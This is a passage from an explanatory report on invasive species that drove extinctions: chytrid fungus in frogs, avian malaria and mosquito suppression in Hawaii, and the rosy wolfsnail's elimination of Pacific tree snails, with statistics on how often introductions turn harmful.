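In the 1980s, 34 of 42 frogs from four species that had not declined were infected, but none of 15 frogs from three species that had declined drastically were. This seems to contradict the other results, but those three species were not the worst affected. Six other declining species were absent or too rare for Heyer to collect after the die-off, so there were no specimens to test.

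Those six all bred in or around streams, where they would have been constantly exposed to the fungus. The three that Heyer could still find breed on land and have no tadpoles in streams or ponds. Boyette and colleagues think these frogs were probably susceptible but seldom exposed. The stable species could apparently survive heavy infections, and may have kept the fungus alive and passed it to more vulnerable species.

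Infected frogs in the declining species may also have died before anyone could collect them, or the survivors may have been able to prevent or clear an infection. The museum samples can't distinguish between these explanations, and 15 frogs is a small sample. If a fifth of the animals in those species had been infected, all 15 frogs would still test negative about 4 per cent of the time.

The results from El Copé suggest that the timing of sampling matters. Researchers there took swabs during the outbreak, while the vulnerable animals were still alive, and found more infection in the species that later disappeared. Heyer returned to Boracéia after the worst losses. If researchers had tested only the declining species from his collection, they would have found no Bd and might have ruled out the disease.

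### Survival since the die-offs

Between 2022 and 2024 biologists swabbed 539 frogs at Boracéia and found Bd on 29.5 per cent of them. The infection rate was 30.1 per cent in species that had declined drastically and 30.4 per cent in those that had not. Boyette and colleagues infer that the formerly declining species have evolved tolerance, meaning they can carry the fungus without dying of it.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by infecting frogs from the site under controlled conditions. Infection rates alone can't distinguish tolerance from lower exposure or a milder fungus. At Boracéia, the team found only 12 of the 17 species in the museum sample, and the other five may be gone from the site or too rare to find. The situation could also worsen, because hybrids of Bd-GPL and Bd-Brazil have become more common there, and some hybrids have been more dangerous than either parent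 in experiments.

Some common midwife toads in the Pyrenees may have a defence against Bd. The fungus reached the western Pyrenees about 19 years ago and nearly wiped out many populations. *One Fungus Has Caused More Extinctions Than Any Other Infectious Disease* (Cockerill, 2026) describes a study that compared young toads from three lakes where populations had recovered with toads from a fourth where the population was doing much worse. Those from the recovered populations began secreting antimicrobial peptides, small proteins that attack microbes, while still tadpoles.

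A toad that already produces peptides would have some protection when it changes into an adult and becomes more vulnerable to the fungus. But a comparison of four lakes can't show that the peptides caused the recovery, and the researchers do not yet know what stops other toads developing the defence early.

Some amphibians that biologists had feared lost have also turned up again. Smithsonian magazine's *Hope Returns to Panama's Forests* (2026) reports the rediscovery of four amphibian populations missing since the mid-2000s. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports that researchers searched environmental DNA from Brazil's southern Atlantic Forest for ten threatened species and found two, including *Cycloramphus cedrensis*, a frog missing for more than 40 years. They also detected Bd at nine of 12 sites where biologists had first reported declines in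 the late 1970s. DNA can't show how many animals are left, but such finds are a reason to keep "presumed extinct" separate from "extinct" in the total of 90.

People have had much less success controlling the disease in the wild. In 2019 Scheele and colleagues called such efforts "unproven". They thought some recoveries might be due to natural selection for resistance, and others to the management of additional threats. Reducing those threats may be one of the more practical ways to help, since it does not require removing the fungus.

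Conservationists have kept some species alive in captivity and are now testing whether they can return to the wild. Nobody had seen a Panamanian golden frog in the wild since 2009. In a recent trial, biologists released 100 captive-bred ones to study how to reintroduce the species, according to Smithsonian magazine. Longo and colleagues warn that releasing highly susceptible animals could increase infection across the whole amphibian community. This risk deserves particular attention with the golden frog because it belongs to the same genus as the harlequin frog that spread so much fungus at El Copé.

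### Malaria in Costa Rica and Panama

*Amphibian collapses increased malaria incidence in Central America* (Springborn, Weill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the loss of amphibians led to more human malaria in Costa Rica and Panama. Fewer amphibians could mean more mosquitoes, because tadpoles and young salamanders eat mosquito larvae and compete with them for food, and some mosquitoes avoid laying eggs where these amphibians live.

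The fungus moved from north-west to south-east through the two countries between the early 1980s and the 2000s, reaching different districts in different years. This allowed the researchers to use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in malaria where amphibians have collapsed with the change over the same period where they have not:

effect = (change in affected districts) − (change in districts not yet affected)

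If cases rise from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 people in the affected districts and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the others, the estimated effect is 1.3 − 0.3, or 1 extra case per 1,000. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that raised malaria everywhere, such as a wet year across the region.

The study covered 136 districts from 1976 to 2016. Malaria increased after the estimated date of amphibian decline and stayed high for several years. During the six-year peak, there were 0.76 to 1.1 extra cases per 1,000 people a year. That is large compared with national rates, which peaked at about 1.5 per 1,000 in Costa Rica and 1.1 in Panama.

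The design works only if nothing else that affects malaria followed the same path at the same time. Springborn and colleagues found that forest loss and rainfall did not, and the result barely changed when they added other possible causes to the analysis or removed them. However, they had field dates for amphibian declines at only some sites and estimated the rest with a model of the fungus's spread.

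They also had no historical data on mosquito numbers, so they could not test whether mosquitoes were the link. The region's main malaria mosquito usually lives below 500 metres, while chytridiomycosis has generally done the most damage at higher elevations. The explanation is still possible, because between 43 and 52 per cent of the two countries' frog, toad and salamander species occur below 500 metres and biologists have recorded declines there too. But nobody had studied how the region's amphibians affect that mosquito. The study provides fairly good evidence that malaria rose after amphibians collapsed, but weaker evidence about why it rose.

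## Mosquitoes and malaria among Hawaii's birds

Birds get malaria too, and one of the parasites that cause it, *Plasmodium relictum*, has helped destroy many of Hawaii's forest birds. The parasite needs a mosquito to carry it from one bird to the next, and Hawaii had no mosquitoes before Europeans arrived. The disease could spread only once the islands had both the parasite and a mosquito that could carry it.

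Malaria's main victims are the honeycreepers, small songbirds that live only in Hawaii. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds* lists 39 of the 56 species as extinct and 11 of the other 17 as endangered or threatened. Malaria cannot have caused all 39 extinctions, because only 23 species have died out since mosquitoes arrived. The Hawaiʻi Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Frequently Asked Questions* counts 26 extinctions, but starts from the arrival of Europeans in 1778.

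### How the mosquito and the parasite arrived

According to tradition, the southern house mosquito reached Hawaii on a ship called the *Wellington*. *The Role of Introduced Diseases in the Extinction of the Endemic Hawaiian Avifauna* (Warner, 1968) quotes an account in which the ship took on water in western Mexico and arrived at Maui in 1826. Sailors refilling the casks there emptied the old dregs, which were full of larvae, into a stream. Early the next year, Hawaiians living near Lahaina complained of an itch caused by a new kind of fly that sang in the ear.

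*Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes to the avian malaria parasite* says only that the mosquito "presumably" first arrived in 1826. The species came to Hawaii several times, and mosquitoes from the southwest Pacific later replaced the original American ones. Stopping the *Wellington* would therefore probably have delayed the invasion rather than prevented it.

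Nobody recorded the parasite's arrival. *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite* dates its discovery in the blood of native birds to the late 1930s, more than a century after the *Wellington*. The usual explanation is that it came with imported birds. Warner thought migrating ducks and shorebirds had been carrying it to Hawaii for thousands of years, and that it only needed a mosquito to spread it. If so, introducing the mosquito would have been enough to start the disease spreading. But later researchers identified the Hawaiian parasites as a single lineage and found little genetic variation within it. This fits a small, recent introduction better than repeated arrivals in many kinds of migratory bird.

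Atkinson (1977), in *A Reassessment of Factors, Particularly Rattus rattus L., That Influenced the Decline*, places the main bird declines at about 1873 to 1887 on Oahu, 1892 to 1900 on the island of Hawaii and 1894 to 1901 on Maui. If malaria came only in the twentieth century, something else must have caused most of these losses. Atkinson gives particular weight to black rats.

Mosquitoes may still have contributed by spreading avian pox, a virus that probably arrived with poultry. Around 1900, naturalists found native birds with swollen feet and faces, and some of the birds could not fly. One of these naturalists, Henry Henshaw, wrote in 1902 that large forests had fallen silent within a few years, although the trees were almost untouched and still full of nectar and fruit.

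### Warner's caged birds

Warner began his experiments with the Laysan finch, a honeycreeper from a remote Hawaiian island that had no southern house mosquitoes. In 1958 he kept 24 of the birds in a cheesecloth-wrapped cage in central Honolulu. None died in two months. He then took off the cloth and opened the windows. Within two weeks six finches had the swellings of early pox, and after a month nearly all had them. The birds gradually weakened and died. Warner could not tell whether they also had malaria, because an accident destroyed the blood samples.

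In 1959 he repeated the test at Lihue, in the lowlands of Kauai, with a proper control group. He put 13 finches outdoors in a cage with mesh wide enough to let mosquitoes in and kept another 13 in a mosquito-proof room. The first outdoor bird died after five nights and the last by the end of the sixteenth. All 13 indoor birds stayed healthy. In one sick bird, parasites occupied 97 per cent of the red blood cells.

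Warner suspected that the outdoor birds had also lost a lot of blood to the mosquitoes. A second trial helps separate the effects of blood loss from those of infection. He exposed five of the control birds for only three nights and then brought them back inside, where nothing could bite them. Three died within 17 days, and the other two had fairly severe malaria.

The finches came from an island without mosquitoes, so they could not show whether birds on the main islands had evolved any resistance. In 1961 Warner caught eight honeycreepers of three species at about 1,200 metres on Kauai, along with 22 Japanese white-eyes, an introduced songbird. He held them behind fine screens in the lowlands for a week and found no parasites in their blood. He then exposed the eight honeycreepers and half of the white-eyes to mosquitoes. Within ten days all eight honeycreepers had acute malaria, even though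 a control programme had cut the local mosquito population by more than half. Only one of the 11 exposed white-eyes was infected, and its infection was light.

Part of the difference was in how the birds slept. White-eyes tucked their bills and faces into their feathers and crouched low on the perch, while honeycreepers left their faces and legs exposed. Warner counted five to ten times as many mosquitoes on or beside the honeycreepers.

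These experiments were small, and the last had no protected group of honeycreepers. Warner also couldn't control how many infected mosquitoes bit each bird, but later researchers could. *Genetic characterization of Hawaiian isolates of Plasmodium relictum reveals mixed-genotype infections* describes trials in which 11 Hawaii ʻamakihi, honeycreepers caught high on Mauna Kea, were each bitten once by an infected mosquito. For the ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service puts the chance of death after one infected bite at 90 per cent.

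With a death rate that high, even rare infected bites can wipe out a population. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a bird population grows at r = 0.2 a year, and that each bird gets b infected bites a year on average. If we ignore immunity in the few survivors, malaria kills birds at a rate of k = 0.9b. This exceeds r when b is above about 0.22, or one infected bite per bird every four and a half years.

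### Where the mosquitoes stop

Cage experiments show that malaria can kill honeycreepers, but they don't show that it emptied the lowland forests of them. In *Investigation of Avian Malaria in Hawai'i's National Parks*, van Riper, van Riper and colleagues wrote that no study had yet conclusively shown that it did. The best evidence from the wild is the elevation at which native birds live.

In the mid-twentieth century the mosquitoes were scarce above roughly 600 metres, and surveys found honeycreepers almost entirely above that height. Farmers and loggers had cleared most lowland forest, so habitat loss could have explained where the birds lived. To check, Warner walked up slopes on Maui and the island of Hawaii in 1959 where native forest still reached below 600 metres. The honeycreepers began rather abruptly at about that height, though the forest looked much the same above and below it.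 Higher up, several species lived in forest that introduced plants had heavily altered. Both findings fit disease better than habitat loss as an explanation.

Rats don't explain such a sharp boundary very well either, though they may have done much of the damage earlier. In *Limiting Factors Affecting Hawaiian Native Birds*, van Riper and Scott (2001) warn against looking for a single cause, because endangered species almost never decline for just one reason. On Lanai, for example, the possible causes are hard to separate. George Munro, who lived there for 20 years, saw the forest birds hold steady or increase until 1923, when a town was built beside the forest. By 1932 they were declining fast, although the forest was intact. Munro blamed disease from the townspeople's poultry, but the new town might also have brought more rats.

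Living above the mosquitoes did not fully protect a species. Many honeycreepers moved downhill to follow flowering trees or escape winter storms, and early naturalists found large numbers dead or dying in sheltered valleys and near the shore afterwards. Henshaw blamed the cold. Warner thought malaria had killed many of them, because the journey they made to escape bad weather now exposed them to infection. Oahu's birds had little room to retreat, because only one of the island's mountains is higher than 1,200 metres.

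### Why the parasite persists

Malaria persisted after the lowland honeycreepers died out because introduced birds act as a reservoir. Warner caught seven white-eyes and ten house finches near Lihue, and all 17 had light infections, with parasites in about 1 per cent of their red blood cells. The birds seemed able to live with the parasite, so mosquitoes could keep picking it up from them.

Pratt (1994), in *Avifaunal Change in the Hawaiian Islands, 1893–1993*, describes Hawaii's lowland birdlife, apart from freshwater species, as entirely introduced. The white-eye had become the most abundant bird in the islands and was also widespread in mountain forests, where it could expose the remaining honeycreepers to infection. *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship broaden avian malaria's distribution* links the disease's wide range to differences in how many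 parasites birds carry and how easily they infect mosquitoes.

Native birds that survive an infection may add to the reservoir. In 1961 an amateur ornithologist reported at least 20 ʻamakihi feeding in the upper part of Honolulu, where mosquitoes could easily reach them. Warner suggested that mosquito control might have reduced transmission enough for the birds to return, or that they might have evolved some resistance. Resistance that let ʻamakihi carry the parasite without dying would help them, but it could also make them a source of infection for more vulnerable species.

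### Warming and the loss of the ʻakikiki

High forests protected honeycreepers because they were too cold for both the mosquito and the parasite. As the climate warms, mosquitoes are moving uphill. The birds can move up too, but only as far as the forest goes, and a mountain usually has less land higher up.

In 1961 Warner trapped his healthy honeycreepers near the Alakaʻi plateau on Kauai and found no malaria in the area. Between 2015 and 2022, biologists monitored the ʻakikiki, a small honeycreeper found only on Kauai, in the same highlands. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) reports that infections increased and adult survival fell sharply, while nesting success stayed fairly stable. In terms of the constant-kill model, k rose while breeding barely changed. The nesting results also make nest predators such as rats an unlikely main cause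 of the decline.

Biologists last saw a wild ʻakikiki on 29 August 2025, and now think the species is extinct in the wild. It is one of the 17 surviving honeycreepers only because conservationists started a captive flock in 2015. The flock had 31 birds in September 2026. By October, only a few ʻakekeʻe, another Kauai honeycreeper, were left in the wild.

### Releasing mosquitoes to suppress mosquitoes

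Conservationists cannot remove every infected bird, so they have tried to reduce the number of mosquitoes using *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside many insects. If a male mosquito carries a strain that is incompatible with his mate's, her eggs do not hatch. According to *Incompatible Insect Technique*, published by the partnership Birds, Not Mosquitoes, researchers collected mosquito eggs in Hawaii, gave the insects an incompatible strain in a mainland laboratory and bred them in large numbers. The partnership releases only the males, which do not bite.

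A simple model shows how this reduces the population. Let W be the number of wild males and R the number of released ones, and suppose all compete equally for mates. A share W/(W + R) of females then mates with wild males and lays fertile eggs. If each female would otherwise leave λ adult daughters, each generation of wild females is

λW/(W + R)

times the size of the last. Take λ = 5 and nine released males for every wild one. The population halves in one generation. If managers then release as many males again, there are 18 for each wild male, and the population falls by about three-quarters. The method works better as mosquitoes become scarcer, provided that the releases continue. If they stop, the remaining females find only wild mates, and at this growth rate the population could return to its original size within two generations.

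The released males die without offspring, so their number never exceeds what people put into the forest. This is the main way they differ from the mosquitoes in the *Wellington*'s water casks, whose descendants spread through the islands without further help, and from the mongooses that sugar planters brought to Hawaii in 1883. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service answers comparisons with the mongoose mostly by pointing to today's stricter regulation, but careful regulators can still make mistakes. A mistake with the males would be easier to reverse, since managers could stop releasing them.

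This safeguard depends on keeping females out of the releases. A laboratory female would carry the same strain as the released males, so it could breed with them and might establish the strain in the wild. Staff therefore sieve out the larger female pupae and can use automated imaging to check the adults.

Releases of male mosquitoes began on Maui in November 2023, with helicopters dropping them in biodegradable pods, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (2024). Researchers first had to develop the method for this species, and nobody had used it for conservation on a large scale before. The plan for Kauai covered about 24,000 hectares. Green Matters reports that 40 million males have been released on the two islands since 2023. *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that the project received more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4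 million from the state.

The number of males released does not show whether malaria declined. *A monitoring framework to assess forest bird population response to landscape scale mosquito suppression* describes the project scientists' plan to find out by comparing bird populations in treated and untreated areas. The loss of the ʻakikiki is not a fair test of the releases, because the Fish and Wildlife Service had already warned around the time they began that some honeycreepers might have only two or three years left.

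By December 2026 Birds, Not Mosquitoes had paused its use of the technique in Hawaii. The Wolbachia Project's *Episode 2* (2026) announced the pause without giving a reason or any results. Any reduction in mosquitoes is likely to fade unless the releases resume or another method replaces them. State agencies and zoos are now preparing to breed more of the declining species in captivity and move others to safer areas. The Geological Survey's long-term goal is to eradicate the mosquito from Hawaii.

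## The rosy wolfsnail, a predator released on purpose

Rats reached Lord Howe and the brown tree snake reached Guam by accident, but people deliberately released the rosy wolfsnail. Between 1955 and 1993, they took this predatory snail from the south-eastern United States to more than 20 island groups, mostly through government programmes. They wanted it to kill another introduced species, the giant African snail. It probably did little to control that pest, but it wiped out dozens of native species.

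Biological control is the use of one species to reduce the numbers of another. Releasing the wolfsnail was one of its worst failures, though other programmes have worked well.

### A pest and a search for its enemies

The giant African snail can grow a shell 15 centimetres long. It reached Hawaii in 1936, and in 1967 someone brought it to Tahiti to breed for food. It soon spread to neighbouring islands, including Moorea, where residents once removed two wheelbarrow-loads from the walls of a single house, according to Clarke, Murray and Johnson (1984), in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*. The snail eats crops and garden plants and can carry a parasitic worm that causes a form of meningitis in people. But the damage to farming may have been exaggerated, and the nuisance may have mattered more, according to Cowie (2001), in *Can snails ever be effective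 and safe biocontrol agents?*

Hawaii's agricultural authorities and sugar planters began looking for predators of the giant African snail in 1947. They started with a small East African snail, *Gonaxis kibweziensis*, which researchers tested on an uninhabited island in the Marianas. The tests showed that it would survive and eat the giant snails, but not that it could reduce their numbers. Nobody examined whether it would eat native snails. In 1952, under intense public pressure, Hawaii's Board of Agriculture released *Gonaxis* before the research was finished.

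In 1955 the board released 616 wolfsnails at three sites on Oahu. Within three years staff had collected 12,000 wolfsnails from those areas to distribute around Oahu, on other Hawaiian islands and abroad. Releases followed in French Polynesia, on Tahiti in 1974 and at an orange plantation on Moorea on 16 March 1977. Two government agricultural agencies approved the Moorea release.

### Why native snails were easier prey

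A wolfsnail finds its prey by following slime trails, along the ground and several metres up trees. Its shell rarely exceeds five centimetres, and a full-grown giant African snail can be three times as long. Cowie describes experiments in which wolfsnails preferred small species and, within a species, small individuals, which they often swallowed whole. At one site on Mauritius, wolfsnails ate mostly native snails and left the giant African snails alone.

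The native tree snails of the Pacific were small enough for the wolfsnail to eat easily. Those of the genus *Partula* are mostly under 2.5 centimetres long. Clarke and colleagues put four of them in a lunch box with one wolfsnail, and it ate them all within 24 hours. The snails had nowhere to hide in the box, but wolfsnails also eat many snails in the wild. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, cites a calculation that a wolfsnail eats 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails a year.

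Tree snails were also slow to replace their losses. *Partula* bear live young, and some species produce only about ten a year. Biologists have documented no natural predators of *Partula*. One Hawaiian tree snail takes three to five years to mature and then has about seven young a year. The giant African snail, by contrast, breeds so fast that even heavy predation might not reduce its numbers.

Gerlach's figures for the island of Raiatea show how quickly this could end. In the early 1990s it had about 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare in invaded areas, enough to eat at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare a year. The highest density of *Partula* before the invasion was 36,667 per hectare. In the constant-kill model, this gives a starting kill rate of

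k = 45,450/36,667 ≈ 1.24 a year

Suppose births only make up for deaths from other causes. If k stayed at 1.24, the wolfsnails would take about eight and a half years to reduce a hectare's *Partula* to one. If they instead went on catching the same number each year as *Partula* became scarce, the last would be gone in about ten months. Of the valleys Gerlach surveyed on Raiatea, the first to be invaded lost their *Partula* within about two years, which is much closer to the second result. The island as a whole took longer because the wolfsnails spread from valley to valley. The risk to each remaining *Partula* probably rose as the others died, since the wolfsnails could live on other kinds of snail. The estimate of how many *Partula* they ate could also be too low.

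### Ten years on Moorea

Geneticists had studied Moorea's seven *Partula* species since the 1960s and mapped where each lived, so Clarke and colleagues could follow the extinctions closely. Nobody had monitored the wolfsnail after its release, but by 1980 it had spread into the forests, and over the next two years it advanced about 1.2 kilometres a year. In 1982 Clarke's team returned to valleys that had yielded large samples of *Partula* as recently as 1980. Four species had vanished from the north-east of the island, and only a few scattered snails of a fifth, *Partula exigua*, remained in the invaded areas.

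They extended the wolfsnail's path on a map and predicted that it would occupy the whole island by 1986 or 1987, eliminating nearly all the remaining *Partula*. The last *Partula* sighting was in November 1986. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) describes a search of 16 valleys the following summer that found wolfsnails but no *Partula*.

A correct prediction published in advance is strong evidence that the wolfsnail was responsible. Nearby Huahine had no wolfsnails in 1991, and *Partula* were abundant there. By 1994 wolfsnails had arrived and *Partula* were almost gone. Large-scale collecting for science and for shell necklaces does not explain the losses. One biologist took about 400,000 *Partula* from across the islands in the early twentieth century, and the snails remained common until the wolfsnail came.

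Murray and colleagues were slightly too pessimistic about Moorea, because searchers later found small surviving populations of one species, *Partula taeniata*. Published totals differ because of such discoveries and because biologists have changed how they classify the snails. The 61 species in the title of Coote and Loève's 2003 paper, *From 61 species to five*, include snails of the related genus *Samoana*. *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* divides the 61 into 57 *Partula* and four *Samoana*. Biologists now recognise 51 *Partula* species in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea. Gerlach estimates that at least 39 of them died out in the wild after the wolfsnail arrived. Ten of the 39 survived in captivity.

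It is harder to establish how many extinctions the wolfsnail caused in Hawaii. The islands had more than 750 native land snail species found nowhere else. In 2001 Cowie cited an estimate that 25 to 35 per cent survived, but thought the true figure might be as low as 10 per cent. Later surveys, which also found new species, suggest that about 290 remain. Habitat destruction, rats and shell collectors had already done much of the damage, so the wolfsnail cannot account for all the missing species. But it has spread beyond the lowlands, where the giant African snail mostly lives, into the mountain forests where many of the surviving native snails live.

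### The warnings and the supposed success

Snail specialists objected from the start. They predicted that the predators would probably destroy native snails and fail to control the pest, according to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* (Christensen, Cowie and colleagues, 2021). Albert Mead, an expert on the giant African snail, published warnings in 1955 and 1956. By 1969, five years before the first release on Tahiti, another specialist's article, "Man meddles with nature—Hawaiian style", had described the damage in Hawaii.

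Supporters of the programme also knew that the wolfsnail ate tree snails in its native Florida. Cowie notes that two of them, Davis and Butler, acknowledged in 1964 that the predators would eat Hawaii's native snails but did not seem to consider this important. Officials could therefore have known that the programme was likely to destroy native species, even though they did not intend it to.

Releases continued partly because they appeared to work. Giant African snails often become extremely numerous after reaching an island and then decline by themselves, perhaps because of disease. Governments tended to release predators when the pest was near its peak, so its numbers would probably have fallen soon anyway. On Moorea the pest peaked in 1978, the year after the wolfsnail's release. But it also declined in valleys the wolfsnail had not reached, and on Huahine, which had no wolfsnails at the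 time.

The studies that claimed success in Hawaii were weak. Davis and Butler reported few young giant African snails where predators were present and concluded that the predators had eaten them, but they had only one predator-free population for comparison. A 1975 study had none, and relied on a single collection of empty shells from each of two sites, made at a time of year when few young snails would be expected. Cowie points out that heavy predation on young snails should have left many small empty shells, although wolfsnails swallow the very smallest whole. Wolfsnails may have had some effect on the pest, but there is no good evidence that they controlled it.

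Another problem was that trained entomologists ran Hawaii's programme. They were used to insects that attack only one or a few species, whereas most predatory snails eat many kinds of prey. Authorities elsewhere often followed Hawaii's recommendations, and the South Pacific Commission, a regional intergovernmental body, was still recommending the wolfsnail in 1984. People introduced it to the Marquesas Islands in 1992 and to Futuna in 1993, despite a ban on releasing it there.

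### Breeding *Partula* and returning them to the wild

The rescue programme began with the geneticists' laboratory colonies. Zoos in Jersey, London and Berlin set up the first breeding groups outside the laboratories in the 1980s, and conservationists collected more species from other islands between 1991 and 1995. *Partula exigua* was already lost because nobody had any in captivity. Some rescued species later died out too, including *Partula turgida*, which a parasite killed off at London Zoo.

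In 1995 conservationists released three snail species into an enclosure on Moorea designed to keep predators out. The snails bred, but staff could not maintain the barriers and wolfsnails repeatedly got in. Releases resumed in 2015 without fences. Staff tie plant pots full of snails to trees and let the snails crawl out. They mark the shells of released snails with paint so they can identify unmarked ones as wild-born.

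Most of the released snails disappeared within months. They may have died or moved out of sight, since even snails marked with ultraviolet paint are hard to find more than five metres up a tree. But in September 2024, researchers found four adults and 13 young of *Partula tohiveana* without paint marks. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the species as the first invertebrate extinct in the wild to be re-established through a coordinated programme of this kind. Its captive population had once fallen to four snails. RZSS's *Once thought lost, a rare snail returns* (2025) reports that the species has moved from extinct in the wild to critically endangered.

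The population of seventeen snails is not yet secure. In September 2025, one wild-born snail was found ten metres outside the release site, the first sign that the group might be spreading. Nearly all the wild-born snails have been less than a metre above the ground, rather than high in tall trees, where conservationists had hoped they would be safer. They have more likely survived because wolfsnails, which have died out on some other islands, are now scarce on Moorea. Tangled vegetation may also make the snails harder to track. The snails' main predator is now the New Guinea flatworm, which people have also released to control the giant African snail.

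Since 2004, biologists have also found scattered native populations in valleys on Tahiti and Moorea. Three of the surviving species have 23 to 46 young a year in captivity, compared with 10 to 25 for species that disappeared. This fits the constant-kill model, since a population that grows faster can withstand more predation. But Gerlach notes that some slow breeders survived where wolfsnails were always rare, and at least two relatively fast breeders did not survive.

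The releases have grown much larger. The Wildlife Society reports that conservationists returned more than 7,000 snails to four islands in one year, the most so far. Bassi (2026), in *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat*, reports that another 500 from Detroit Zoo were on their way to Tahiti in September 2026. Similar work has begun in Hawaii with the tree snail *Achatinella fuscobasis*. A scientist collected its last 11 known members in 1991. Parolari (2026), in *En 1991, un científico recogió los últimos 11 caracoles de una especie*, reports that 50 of their descendants are back in the forest on Oahu, inside a protective enclosure.

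### Biological control that worked

Christensen and colleagues strongly criticise biological control against snails, but they do not reject biological control altogether. They cite two Hawaiian programmes that succeeded with no known environmental harm, one against the spiralling whitefly and the other against the erythrina gall wasp. The Convention on Biological Diversity describes biological control as very cost-effective against some widespread invasive species, provided that authorities assess the risks and take a precautionary approach. Chemical and mechanical control often has to continue indefinitely, whereas an established natural enemy maintains itself.

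That advantage also makes a mistake hard to reverse. The main safeguard is to choose a specialist. An insect that can live only on the pest should decline as the pest does, for the same reason that a disease with one host tends to fade out. It will probably leave some of the pest alive, but the aim is usually to reduce damage rather than exterminate the species. A generalist like the wolfsnail can survive on other prey after the pest declines, and may eliminate that prey.

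Modern programmes therefore test a candidate on native species as well as the pest before release, and should reject it if it attacks the native species. The wolfsnail would easily fail this test. Researchers should also show that the candidate can reduce the pest's numbers, and monitor the pest and native species after release. Cowie found that even recent tests rarely covered indirect effects, such as changes elsewhere in the food web, and that hardly anyone monitored these effects after a release.

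The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted international guidelines for biological control in 1995 and revised them in 2005 and 2017. Christensen and colleagues think the guidelines deal mainly with plant health and treat harm to other species as an afterthought. A separate 12-point code covers the control of weeds, but in 2021 the researchers knew of no equivalent for animal pests.

They also dispute a common defence of modern practice, that untrained people working without state supervision caused the old disasters. Hawaii had regulated biological control since 1944, and its government released the wolfsnail anyway. Better rules have not always prevented similar decisions. Samoa's agriculture ministry released the New Guinea flatworm between 1996 and 2001, after the international guidelines came out, and in 2016 the Solomon Islands' biosecurity agency was still promoting the flatworm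 and moving it to new areas.

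## What the invasions share, and how often introductions turn destructive

The five invasions differ in how the killer travelled, what it killed and how long people took to work out what was happening.

| | Rats | Brown tree snake | Chytrid fungus | Avian malaria | Rosy wolfsnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Ships, fishing boats and wrecks | Salvaged military cargo | Live amphibians traded for food, research and pets | Mosquito larvae in ships' water; parasite probably in imported birds | Government release programmes |
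| Intended? | Mostly not | No | No | No | Yes |
| What sustained it as victims declined | Seeds, insects and other food | Lizards | Tolerant frogs and tadpoles | Introduced birds | Other snails |
| Years from arrival to recognition | About 1 (Big South Cape) | About 40 | About 24 (Ecuador) | Over 130 from the mosquito's arrival; unknown for the parasite | 5 (Moorea) |
| Main victims | Birds, bats, insects, snails | Forest birds, small mammals | Frogs, especially stream breeders | Honeycreepers | Tree snails |
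| Could people remove it? | Yes, from many islands | No, only reduce it locally | No proven method in the wild | No; mosquito releases paused | No, though it has become scarce on Moorea |

The table gives the number of years between each invader's arrival and the first good evidence that it was doing the damage. This delay depended less on how conspicuous the invader was than on whether somebody already knew its victims well. People noticed the losses fastest on Big South Cape and Moorea, where naturalists had surveyed the native animals before the predator arrived.

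All five invaders had other food or hosts to live on, and their victims had little defence against them. In the constant-kill model, this combination keeps the kill rate k above the victims' growth rate r. But this report includes these cases because they ended in extinctions, so they can't show how often species with the same features cause them. Many introduced animals have varied diets and have never wiped out another species.

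The cases differ most in whether people could undo the invasion. Poison bait has cleared rats from many islands, but nobody has an equivalent for the chytrid fungus. The islands factsheet in IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* lists the lack of ways to control fungal diseases of plants and animals among the main gaps in knowledge. Roy and colleagues report that most attempts to eradicate or contain marine invaders have failed.

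### How many established species do harm

Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 alien species established somewhere in the world, and people record about 200 new ones each year. Studies have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, or about 9.5 per cent. At least 218, or about 0.6 per cent of all established alien species, have caused local extinctions, in which a native species disappears from one place but may survive elsewhere. The share that has caused a global extinction is presumably smaller.

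The risk varies a great deal between groups. Researchers have documented harm from 22 per cent of established alien invertebrates, 14 per cent of vertebrates, 11 per cent of microbes and 6 per cent of plants. The order changes for local extinctions, where a second IPBES factsheet, on trends and impacts, shows that vertebrates make up 50.9 per cent of the invaders responsible and plants 15.4 per cent. These percentages imply that roughly 110 of 3,300 established alien vertebrates (3.4 per cent) and 34 of 17,700 plants (0.2 per cent) have caused local extinctions. An established alien vertebrate has therefore been more than 15 times as likely as an alien plant to eliminate a native species somewhere.

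Only two or three of the 218 species (1.2 per cent) are microbes. Yet Scheele and colleagues estimate that Bd alone has contributed to 90 confirmed or presumed extinctions in the wild. In a count of destructive species, Bd has the same weight as a predator that eliminated one lizard species from one island.

The records used to calculate how often introductions turn harmful are incomplete. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, compiled a database of 37,591 established alien species in 264 regions, and they regard the total as a minimum. They found records of very few bacteria and protozoa, and think every regional list is probably incomplete. More importantly, the database covers only species that became established, so it leaves out every species that arrived and died out, including those whose arrival nobody noticed. Counting them would lower the share of introductions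 that turn harmful.

The count of harmful species is also too low. Sun, Everts and colleagues pointed out in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions* (2026) that only about a tenth of alien species have documented ecological effects, largely because measuring them takes long-term data or experiments. The other nine-tenths include harmless species and species that nobody has studied. Counting every harmful species would raise the share of introductions known to be destructive, but nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

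The chance p that an introduced species turns harmful is the chance e that it becomes established, multiplied by the chance h that an established species does harm:

p = e × h

The IPBES figures suggest that about 9.5 per cent of introduced species that become established turn out to be harmful. If one introduced species in ten becomes established, just under 1 per cent of all introduced species become harmful. If half become established, the share is nearly 5 per cent.

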